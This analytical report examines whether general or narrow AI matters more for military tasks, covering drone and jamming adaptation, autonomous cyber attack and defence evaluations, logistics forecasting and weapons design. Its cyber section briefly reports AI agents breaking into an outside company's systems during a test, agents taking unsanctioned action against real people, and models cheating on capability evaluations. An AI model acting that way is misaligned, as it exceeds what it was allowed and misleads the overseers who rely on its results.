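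The signal itself can show what an unknown radar is for. A simple radar waits for an echo before it sends the next pulse, so if the time between pulses is T and the speed of light is c, its maximum range is

cT / 2

A gap of 1 millisecond between pulses gives a range of 150 km, which suggests a radar that searches for distant aircraft. A gap of 0.1 milliseconds gives 15 km, which could mean a radar guiding a gun or short-range missile. Some radars deliberately break this rule, so the software also has to consider other clues, such as whether the beam sweeps the sky or stays on one aircraft.

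The system can then try different kinds of jamming and keep the one that works best, but it may struggle to tell which one that is. A radar may change frequency because the jamming is working or because its operator does so routinely, and it may keep tracking the aircraft while appearing to have lost it. An enemy could also transmit misleading signals to corrupt the training data. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* treats the data, algorithms and computing power behind military AI as targets for both electromagnetic and cyber attack.

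Armed forces publish few results from combat, so it is hard to say how well electronic warfare systems that use AI cope with a truly new radar. The parts of these systems that must react within milliseconds use narrow AI. A general model could help analysts later, for instance by comparing an unfamiliar signal with captured manuals and interrogation reports.

### How long a capability stays useful

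A simple model shows why the speed of adaptation matters. If a capability works for time C before the enemy counters it, and a fix takes time U, the capability works for a share of the time equal to

C / (C + U)

Suppose the enemy needs six weeks to counter each version.

| Time to field a fix (U) | Share of time the capability works |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 33% |
| 6 weeks | 50% |
| 2 weeks | 75% |
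| 1 week | 86% |

Cutting U from 12 weeks to 11 adds about two percentage points, while cutting it from two weeks to one adds 11 points. A tool that saves a week therefore helps an army far more if it already adapts quickly.

The enemy can also use AI. If it counters each version in three weeks instead of six, an army that still needs 12 weeks for a fix has a working capability 20% of the time. If the army also halves its time, to six weeks, the share returns to 33% and neither side has gained on this measure.

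The model makes adaptation look more abrupt than it usually is. Jamming tends to lower a drone's success rate without reducing it to zero, and units can switch to another type of drone. An army that stocks radio-controlled, fibre-optic and vision-guided drones may keep attacking while engineers fix one type. It can also develop its next fix before the enemy counters the current one.

### General AI in the workshop

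Constant change seems to favour general AI. A narrow tracking system cannot work out why drones have started to miss, but an agent could read pilots' reports, compare flight logs, suggest that a new jammer is responsible and rewrite the radio software. It could do this for many units at once. Diagnosis is hard because a broken link may be due to enemy jamming, friendly jamming, a hill or a pilot's mistake.

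This argument concerns the use of general AI to develop weapons. The weapon itself could still use a small, narrow program for steering, which a general agent would update. Banning general models only in fielded weapons would then be a small disadvantage, but extending the ban to development could slow down every later version.

Ukraine already has a large AI drone industry that does not rely on general AI agents. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). Bondar found that developers favour small models, which they can train on small datasets and update quickly as Russian decoys and camouflage change. They also build on free, publicly available vision software. Grossman and Goldman likewise argue that a good enough model with the right data, properly deployed, matters more than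 the most advanced model.

Building and adapting hardware also takes time that better programming cannot remove. Fitting the Ukrainian ZIR guidance kit to a new kind of drone takes several weeks to a month because each design needs manual adjustment. The American company Shield AI could build 120 drones a year when Ukraine ordered more than 200, so the order represented at least 20 months of production. Russia's switch from eight-element to 12-element antennas took about 13 months, judging by when each version became known, and required new electronics as well as new code.

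Suppose a 12-week fix consists of two weeks of diagnosis, two of programming, three of testing and five of building and installation. An agent that did the diagnosis and programming almost instantly would reduce U to eight weeks. With C at six weeks, the capability would then work 43% of the time instead of 33%. Halving the time for testing, building and installation would have the same effect.

The agent does much better when the fix is only software. If testing and installation take half a week in total, removing the four weeks of diagnosis and programming cuts U from 4.5 weeks to 0.5 and raises the share from 57% to 92%. A new frequency-hopping pattern might need only software if the drone's radio can already transmit on the new channels.

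The smaller the improvement from a fix, the more test flights engineers need to confirm it. If a new version raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, a dozen or so flights would probably reveal it. To detect a rise from 70% to 80% reliably, engineers need about 290 flights of each version. Simulation can reduce that number, but only if it reproduces the new jammer accurately, and engineers may know little about the jammer at first. Ukraine can also learn from thousands of combat flights, which an army at peace doesn't have.

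General agents would therefore probably help most with software fixes, and would help a country with few engineers more than they would help Ukraine. They would also help the enemy's engineers find weaknesses. Bondar reports that rivals can copy drone hardware within weeks, while encryption protects the software for longer. If agents made it easier to analyse captured software, C would shrink too.

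### Mass, hiding and finding

In the RAND report on four competitions in future warfare, Burdette and his co-authors consider what happens when both sides adapt. They expect AI to favour quantity over quality, because uncrewed systems are becoming cheaper and more capable. They expect command to remain a mixture of central and local decisions, since front-line units and headquarters each know things that the other doesn't. They also think AI could make networks more resilient to cyberattack in the long term.

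The report's case for quantity rests partly on Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition in which a force's strength equals the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of 300 superior jets, each destroying nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, against 950 simpler drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. But the law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight. If jamming kept 6% of the drones out, their strength would fall to about 797,000 and the jets would win.

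Burdette and his co-authors expect AI to help both hiders and finders. Faster merging of sensor data helps the finder, but a hider can respond with what they call "fog of war machines", which coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic and time real movements for gaps in satellite coverage. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), which War on the Rocks first published, had already suggested that a hider could add signs of fakery to its genuine signals. The enemy would then have few clean examples of real traffic from which to learn how fakes differ.

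ScienceBlog reports a mathematical argument that favours the hider. Combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. That alone doesn't protect the hider, because a good but imperfect answer may be enough, as it is in weapon assignment, which is also NP-hard. The stronger argument is that AI cannot analyse information it does not have. If a real launcher and a decoy produce identical signals, a more intelligent model cannot tell them apart without a new kind of evidence. Small Wars Journal (2025) cites the warning that "visibility is not the same as understanding", because even a clear view of troops does not reveal what they intend to do.

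Generality may be more useful for this kind of deception than for steering a drone. An optimisation program can schedule decoys and movements, and a narrow model can generate a fake radar signal. But a convincing false headquarters also needs plausible messages, supply requests and conversations that stay consistent for weeks, and language models are well suited to writing these. The finder can use a similar model to look for contradictions. Burdette and his co-authors doubt that the United States can count on gaining an unassailable lead by adopting AI first, so they recommend that it invest in AI tools for deception and plan for opponents who adapt.

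## Cyber operations

General agents save the most time on drone work when a fix requires only software changes. In cyber operations, which attack or defend computer networks, the weapon and most of the target are software, so manufacturing and physical testing cause far less delay.

Attackers usually study a network, gain access to one machine, extend that access to others, and then steal information or disrupt a service. They try to avoid notice throughout. Defenders look for flaws and patch them, watch for intruders, and restore whatever an attack has damaged.

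### Scanners, fuzzers and the first autonomous systems

Each of the older tools helps with one part of this work. A scanner checks machines against a list of known flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of slightly altered inputs and records those that make it crash, since a crash often points to an unknown flaw. An anomaly detector learns a network's normal activity and flags anything unusual. Most of its alerts are false because hostile events are rare, as in the search for missile launchers.

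Traditionally, people connected these tools and decided what to do with the results. In 2016, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge contest tested whether software could do this alone. Without using language models, autonomous systems attacked and defended specially written programs on a purpose-built operating system (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*).

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, added language models and moved to real open-source software. It tested only defence. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, searching for planted flaws and writing patches. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. The average cost was about $152 per task.

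| Team | Points for finding flaws | Points for patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

The final scores, which also include points for assessing and linking bug reports, reflect reliability as much as technique. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring to the end, while those of Trail of Bits and Theori stopped partway through. The system from the team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and used language models only for supporting tasks. It came second at finding flaws but scored badly on patches because of a bug in how it submitted them.

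Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws to see what the language models added, and it found 34. The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, which the researchers credit largely to language models. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow strict formats that random changes break. A language model can read the code and work out the format. Theori, whose system relied most on language models, scored highest at finding Java flaws.

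This comparison probably favors the fuzzer, because the fuzzer ran only on the parts of each program known to contain a flaw. The teams' systems had to search entire programs and manage their own computers.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Finding a flaw is one stage of an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, from studying the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

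The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and its later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Those for the Chinese model Kimi K3 come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps reached |
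|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

All of these are general models. By July 2026, the strongest publicly released ones were completing the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. But ten attempts is a small sample, so a model with a true success rate of 45% would score three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often.

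A modest improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can make it much more likely to complete a long attack. If an agent completes each of 32 steps with probability p, it completes them all with probability p³², which is about 10% at 93% per step and about 60% at 98.4%. This model is crude because real agents can retry a failed step.

The simulation is also easier than attacking a real, defended network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but not necessarily well-defended ones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used a separate set of simulated networks, similarly concluded in June that leading systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

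### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also measures the length of the separate cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, using the time human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Tasks would be 2.8 times as long after a year at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

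The speed of the current trend is unclear because the test has almost no difficult tasks left. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, so the results understate what the models can do with more. But cheating may inflate the scores, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

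### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified it as "Critical", the first model to reach that level on the company's scale. A model qualifies if, without a person guiding it, it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

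Astra's perfect score on a standard test of attacks on known flaws is weak evidence of its ability, because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, it failed to use the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides better evidence from tests in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and turned them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

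The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", but the difference between their findings matters for military use because a rival's most important networks are likely to be among its best protected.

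Irregular's tests of evasion (avoiding detection) also showed almost no progress, with Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. A criminal may need to stay hidden for only a few hours, but an armed force may want to keep its access for months before a war.

### Whether a cyber-only model could compete

If a state bound by a narrow-only limit trained a model to be excellent at cyber operations and poor at everything else, most of the evidence suggests that the model would fall behind general models.

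AI models are improving at cyber tasks at nearly the same rate as at general programming. AISI compares its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks with results from the research non-profit METR, which imply that the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months. One would expect similar rates if both skills depend on the same ability to read code, plan and recover from mistakes, though the similarity doesn't prove that one skill causes the other.

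Long attacks seem to require more of that general ability than short tasks do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with closed American models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short cyber tasks, but only a model released almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. AISI cautions that the results do not show whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

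Specialization brought little benefit in the AI Cyber Challenge. Two teams fine-tuned open models for the contest, but only one used its fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues also compared a general coding agent with an agent designed for security patches. The general agent correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws for about $120, and the specialized one patched 31 for about $222. Both agents used the same general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the comparison tests their instructions and tools rather than their training. A better test would train one large model only on code and security material and another of the same size on everything, then give both the same simulated network.

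Existing security models are usually built on general ones. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with further training on security texts, and Google built Sec-Gemini on Gemini. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved defenders access to more of Astra's cyber abilities without changing the underlying model. Any of these models could still summarise a report or draft a plan, even if a state called it "cyber-only".

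Even a model trained from the start for cyber work would be hard to keep narrow. To navigate an unfamiliar network, it has to understand manuals, error messages and notes people left for one another. It also has to write programs, and a model that can write one to attack a server can probably write one to schedule supply convoys. Inspectors would therefore find it hard to prove that the model lacked other skills.

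The case for dividing the work into small parts is better. Trail of Bits came second in DARPA's final by breaking problems into well-defined steps and using mid-priced language models only where older tools fell short. A state could go further by using fuzzers and small trained classifiers for most of the steps. It might keep much of its ability to find flaws, since the fuzzer alone found more than half of those DARPA had planted. But it would probably keep much less of its ability to attack an unfamiliar network, where the next step depends on what the last one revealed.

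### Military agents for attack and defence

The US Army is already looking for AI agents that can attack enemy networks. The Intercept uncovered contractor documents that revealed its plan, ECHOTRIBBLE, and Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* summarises them. Army Cyber Command runs the programme with a defence non-profit in Georgia, and companies were invited to submit proposals through a public notice in July 2026. The documents describe the programme's missions as mainly offensive. According to the project's page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", but Eubank, who heads the command, has said that a human checks all of its agents' work for now. It isn't publicly known whether the programme has produced a working tool.

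Experts told The Intercept that such agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to their targets. Recent accidents support that concern. During a cyber test, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A military agent that strayed in this way could expose an operation or damage a neutral country's network. A scanner or fuzzer carries less of this risk because it doesn't choose its own next step.

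Armed forces also depend on companies for the best models. OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. A government can instead download an open model and run it on its own computers, but in AISI's comparison the leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

The reported time savings in cyber defence are large but poorly documented. Hetrick claims, for example, that an agent cut an Army cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. In DARPA's final, the systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. But many automatic patches are wrong. The general coding agent's patches passed automatic tests for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them, some because they stopped a crash without removing its cause. Reviewing the patches from both agents took two person-weeks. If people must check every patch, review will limit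 how fast a defender can fix flaws, much as it limits how fast staff can approve targets.

General agents can also give attackers something new to steal. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security products. An army connects a model to separate records on maintenance, supplies and deployments, and the model works out which units will soon be unready to fight. No single record contains that assessment, but an intruder who reached the model could get it with one question.

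### Whether large numbers of agents would change the balance

Mitre (2025), a RAND researcher, asked in testimony to the US Senate what would happen if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of people. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* suggests that this could upset the balance between cyber offence and defence. In the extreme case, it might allow a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to retaliate with cyberattacks.

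Weisiger doubts that better cyberattacks would leave an enemy defenceless. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, and its attacks did real harm, but they did not disable Ukrainian society. He adds that even a very capable AI has no reliable way into an air-gapped network, one with no connection to outside systems. The evidence from Ukraine is strong for operations run by people but weaker for agents like Astra, which did not exist when he wrote in November 2025.

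Cost would not be much of an obstacle to making large numbers of attempts. AISI put the cost of one attempt at its simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a million attempts would cost $85 million, less than a single fighter aircraft often costs. Newer models may cost more per attempt, but the comparison would probably still hold.

Detection limits what numbers can achieve against a single target. Suppose that each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attackers out for good. With unlimited attempts, the chance of eventual success is

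s / (s + d)

If s is 10% and d is 30%, this gives 25%, whether the attacker has 40 agents or a million. But against 1,000 separate targets with the same odds, the attacker would expect 250 successes. Large numbers of agents are therefore a greater threat to a country's many ordinary networks, such as those of small suppliers and local utilities, than to its few best-protected ones. If a network has no outside connection, s is close to zero for any remote agent.

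Large numbers of agents help more in the search for unknown flaws, because attackers can study a copy of the software on their own computers without alerting anyone. Defenders can search the same software, though, and a patch can make months of an attacker's work useless. If the defender's agents find and fix 80 of the 100 flaws the attacker has found, the attacker still has 20, and one may be enough to break in. The defender also has to install the patches, which is often slow on industrial equipment and weapons because a faulty update could stop them working.

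A state without general agents could still isolate its most important networks and keep spare equipment ready. These measures would not protect the ordinary networks its forces rely on for fuel, transport and repairs, where a rival's agents could find flaws faster than the state's staff could fix them.

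## Logistics, weapons design and war production

Much of the AI in military logistics either predicts a quantity, such as how many pumps a squadron will need next month, or searches for the cheapest plan within fixed limits. Success at both tasks is easy to measure, so specialized systems should do well.

### Forecasting spare parts

The DOD Inspector General (2023), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that the services' forecasts of the spare parts they would need were only 20% accurate in fiscal year 2021. Some services overstated their needs for certain parts by $767 million and ordered $355 million worth of others that they had not forecast. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) later set a target of 85% for "planned support accuracy" by September 2026, though this may not measure the same thing as the 20% figure.

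A simple forecast treats failures as random events with a known average rate. If a squadron expects λ failures of a part in a month, the chance that s spares will be enough is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λˢ/s!)

With two expected failures, five spares are enough 98% of the time. If heavy wartime flying triples expected failures to six, the same five are enough only 45% of the time. The error lies in the failure rate, and peacetime records are a poor guide to the rate in war, so a better formula would not help much.

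*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, RAND, 2024) tested whether machine learning could improve the 30-day supply of parts that A-10C attack aircraft take on deployment. The Air Force's existing method predicted failures of many parts badly. The machine-learning models predicted them better and were much more cost-effective, but the existing method came quite close to them when the researchers updated it with recent data. Much of the gain therefore came from using recent data, which an air force could do with ordinary statistics.

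Getting the records was the hard part, because staff had to extract them by hand through nested menus and then clean them. An agent could plausibly do much of this work, so a general model might help more with preparing the data than with forecasting. The RAND team also advised the Air Force not to use AI for the next step, deciding which depot should send which part to which base. Optimization software already does this, and splitting the failures among many bases would leave too few examples for a model to learn from.

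### Predicting breakdowns

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair records to replace a part shortly before it fails. *AI for Fleet Readiness Across the U.S. Department of Defense*, by the software company C3 AI, describes one such system. The company's engineers combined seven to ten years of Air Force data from 10 to 12 sources and trained 30 classifiers, each of which estimates the probability that an important aircraft subsystem will fail.

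The military services report large benefits. Most of the results below come from GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit of predictive maintenance. The last two come from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brought C3 AI's product to the Air Force and Army.

| Equipment | Reported change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Army CH-47 helicopters | Parts costs down 23% | GAO |
| Army UH-60 helicopters | Parts costs down 16% | GAO |
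| Marine Corps amphibious vehicles | Down time reduced by 32% | GAO |
| Navy fighter aircraft | About 80% fewer in-flight episodes of pilots losing performance, for instance from lack of oxygen | GAO |
| Air Force priority subsystems | Unscheduled maintenance down 40% | DIU |
| Army aircraft | Severe in-flight malfunctions down 24% | DIU |

These are the services' own figures, and GAO found that most had no measures that could separate the effect of prediction from that of other changes. The Navy adopted its tool in 2019, after pilots' episodes had risen from 13 to 165 a year, and other safety measures may have caused part of the later fall. The reported savings are also hard to interpret. The Air Force said it had avoided 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance on eight C-5 cargo aircraft, worth $1.2 million. That is about $14,000 an hour, so the estimate must include much more than mechanics'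 wages.

Individual cases are more convincing. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours, and the early warning may have saved two lives.

Predicting part failures more accurately may bring little extra benefit. In a simulation of fleet maintenance, Semmel (2026) found that gains diminished once predictions of a part's remaining life were moderately accurate. A mechanic with two weeks' warning and the spare part in stock gains little from knowing the exact day of failure. A general model that predicted failures slightly better than a specialist one would therefore probably change readiness very little.

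The slow spread of predictive maintenance also points to obstacles other than AI. The Pentagon issued its first policy on it in 2002, but 20 years later the services still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Units couldn't always order a part before the old one broke, and some maintainers were reluctant to change their habits. As of summer 2026, most of the Air Force's AI work on maintenance and supply was still experimentation or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Col. Timothy Spaulding, who manages bomber programmes, said that getting reliable insights from decades of B-52 data was "very difficult to do in practice".

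General models have a clearer role where the information is in documents. The Air Force uses AI to read papers for the KC-46 tanker's airworthiness evaluation and point engineers to anything abnormal. Its officials are also considering combining maintenance data with manuals so that mechanics can find faults more easily. Rodney Stevens, a training official, told reporters that companies were offering language models and agents that look for places where a supply chain depends on a single factory.

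### Supply routes and long wars

Routing is also a narrow problem. If a convoy has a chance qᵢ of being lost on each stretch of road, its chance of getting through is

(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

A program can convert the risk qᵢ on each stretch of road into a "length" of −ln(1 − qᵢ), then find the safest route with the same shortest-path methods as a car's navigation system. For example, a road with three stretches of 3% risk each gives the convoy a 91% chance of getting through, while a detour with a single stretch of 8% risk gives it 92%. Finding the detour is easy for the program. It is harder to estimate the risks and to vary the routes, which is necessary because an enemy who sees every convoy take the detour will attack it there.

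Pruet and colleagues suggest that general AI could help by planning further ahead. They describe "trap" decisions, which look good at first but turn out badly several steps later, and give reorganizing supply lines as a classic example. Suppose a commander moves most of the fuel to a forward port. Deliveries improve for a week, but if the enemy closes the port on the tenth day, the force is stranded. A staff that can reliably plan only seven days ahead would miss the danger. An ordinary optimization program can plan 14 days ahead, but it would detect the danger only if someone had thought to include the port's closure.

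Poor data limits every kind of planner. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, admitted that the department had underestimated how long wars last. He said the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at understanding its data as a whole, according to Harper. His office is trying to connect supply records back to manufacturers, before the government owns the goods, to prepare for wars of 90, 120 or 180 days.

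Stanley's admission is more credible than his claims of success because officials have less reason to exaggerate failures. The gap is also large. At the pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, a 180-day war would involve more than 60,000 targets. A language model could help by matching invoices and parts lists that companies write in different formats. But if a subcontractor doesn't report how many engines it can build, even a very capable model can produce only a guess.

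### AI in weapons design

Engineers test most ideas for a new missile in simulation before they build anything. A detailed simulation of the airflow around one shape may take hours. A surrogate model is a fast approximation trained on the results of such simulations. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 shapes at 10 hours of computing each and train a neural network on the results. If the network then takes a hundredth of a second per shape, it can score a million new shapes in under three hours, compared with 10 million hours to simulate them all.

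Engineers still have to run the best few shapes through the full simulation, because a search tends to select shapes that the surrogate overrates. If all million shapes were equally good and the surrogate's random errors had a standard deviation of 2%, the top-scoring shape would look almost 10% better than average. The surrogate can also be badly wrong about shapes unlike those it learned from.

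Generative design uses a program that proposes shapes, scores them for qualities such as strength and fuel capacity, and alters the best ones for another round. Materials search works similarly. A model predicts the properties of thousands of possible compounds, and a laboratory makes the few that look most promising. These are narrow tools because people choose the goal and the range of options.

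An agent could do more of the researcher's job than a surrogate model could. It could read the literature, choose a hypothesis, write the simulation code, run the experiment if the laboratory has suitable robots, and decide what to try next. If every wing shape performed badly, an agent might suggest a missile without wings, while a surrogate would return the least bad shape.

GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser is the closest an agent has come to developing a weapon by itself, and it involved only software. Physical research is slower to show results. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that generative AI was beginning to show promise in the search for high-temperature superconductors, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. They added that there were very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

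### The 16-week cruise missile

One frequently repeated claim is that AI took the Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile (RAACM) from concept to flight test in 16 weeks. The missile comes from CoAspire, a small Virginia company. Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and two other former officials repeat the claim in The Daily Signal's *AI Isn’t the Future of Our National Security. It’s the Present* and call the development "revolutionary".

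Divergent (2025), which printed the body, wings and fins of CoAspire's cruise missile, says in its press release that the first parts were due within 10 weeks and ground tests within 14, and that the missile flew after 16 weeks. But the release also says that Divergent's team worked from "CoAspire's unique cruise missile design", so a design existed before the team began. The 16 weeks seem to cover only the work on the missile's structure, though that is still fast.

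The whole missile took much longer. CoAspire received its Air Force contract in April 2023, according to a profile from the Navy's small-business research programme (Navy SBIR, 2024). The missile used components from a training bomb the company had started developing in 2020. In May 2024, 13 months after the contract, CoAspire still planned to fly a 3D-printed version "in the very near future".

Other recent missiles were also developed quickly. Defense News' *US Air Force tests new rapidly developed cruise missile* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Air Force tested a live warhead on a missile from its Extended Range Attack Munition (ERAM) programme, less than 16 months after awarding contracts to two small companies, CoAspire and Zone 5. The Aviationist's *Rusty Dagger Extended Range Attack Munition Tested from F-16* (2026) identifies the missile as Rusty Dagger, Zone 5's design.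 Lockheed Martin's *The CMMT Fast Track to Flight* describes a first flight 10 months after initial concept design, though that test missile glided without power.

| Missile | Period counted | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RAACM, structure | Start of Divergent's work to first flight | 16 weeks (company claim) |
| RAACM, whole missile | Contract to flight of the printed version | More than 13 months |
| ERAM (Rusty Dagger) | Contract to live-warhead test | Under 16 months |
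| CMMT-D | Initial concept design to first glide | 10 months |

How much AI sped up development is unclear, because Divergent combined AI-driven design with 3D printing and robotic assembly, and CoAspire saved time by using commercial parts and earlier technology. A simple missile is also quicker to develop than a complicated one, with or without AI. The design software appears to have been narrow, since it searched for a structure that held the most fuel while staying strong enough and cheap to make.

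### Amdahl's law and twelve-year programmes

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a longer process. If a part takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a ten-year weapon programme spends three years on design, AI that makes design ten times faster would shorten the programme to 7.3 years, because the other seven years of work would be unchanged. That is an overall speed-up of 1.37 times, and even instant design would only shorten the programme to seven years.

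This table gives the length of the same ten-year programme for other values.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 years | 9.1 years | 9 years |
| 30% | 8.5 years | 7.3 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 5.5 years | 1.9 years | 1 year |

Generality matters because it can increase the share of a programme that AI speeds up. In a ten-year programme, a surrogate model that makes simulation instant but affects only 10% of the programme saves one year, while an agent that doubles the speed of half the programme saves two and a half. The agent might do this by helping with design, writing flight software, analysing test data and drafting the documents that regulators and auditors require.

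Real programmes take even longer than ten years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports an average of over 12 years to deliver a capability and projects that it will rise. If design took 30% of 12 years, making it ten times faster would cut the total to about 8.8 years. The average isn't broken down into design, testing and production, so it can't confirm the 30% share.

GAO's findings suggest that much of the delay comes from problems that faster drawing and simulation won't fix. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes had immature technologies when they entered a fast-track scheme intended to finish within five years. If a missile's engine is unreliable, for example, AI might help to fix it, but engineers would still have to build and test it.

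Many programmes also lack the digital groundwork for AI. GAO found that few had digital twins (virtual copies that stay linked to the real system) that fully met its standards, and few tested a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment. Most reported staff shortages and said they had not replaced people who left. Unlike a surrogate model for airflow, general agents could take over some of those people's reading and paperwork.

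Amdahl's law can also understate the benefit of better design. If a better first design cuts the flight tests a missile needs from six rounds to three, AI has shortened testing without making any single test faster. Halving a test phase that takes 40% of a ten-year programme would save two years, compared with the 2.7 years saved by making design work ten times faster.

### Tenfold faster research on finding submarines

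Pruet and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how faster research could affect nuclear deterrence. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. By 2040, the technology would reach a level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have deployed for the first time. Pruet and colleagues estimate that sensing science would already be 50 years ahead of what planners could have expected by the time that submarine retired.

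A navy cannot easily redesign a submarine after building it, so if sensors improved this much, the newest submarines might be easy to find for their whole working lives. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast. According to the OpenAI paper, nobody can yet soundly project AI's effect on science.

One route it mentions is magnetic detection. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and very sensitive superconducting sensors could detect the disturbance. These sensors would be easier to use at sea if researchers found superconductors that worked at higher temperatures.

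Even a much better magnetic sensor would fall far short of making the ocean transparent. A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a sensor that is 10 times as sensitive can detect it only about 2.2 times as far away. If today's sensor had a range of 1 km, covering a million square kilometres at one moment would take about 320,000 sensors. It would still take about 69,000 of the better sensors, and someone would have to build them, place them at sea and power them. Natural magnetic noise would reduce the range further. Narrow AI can help separate a submarine's signal from that noise, but designers could also use AI to make submarines less magnetic.

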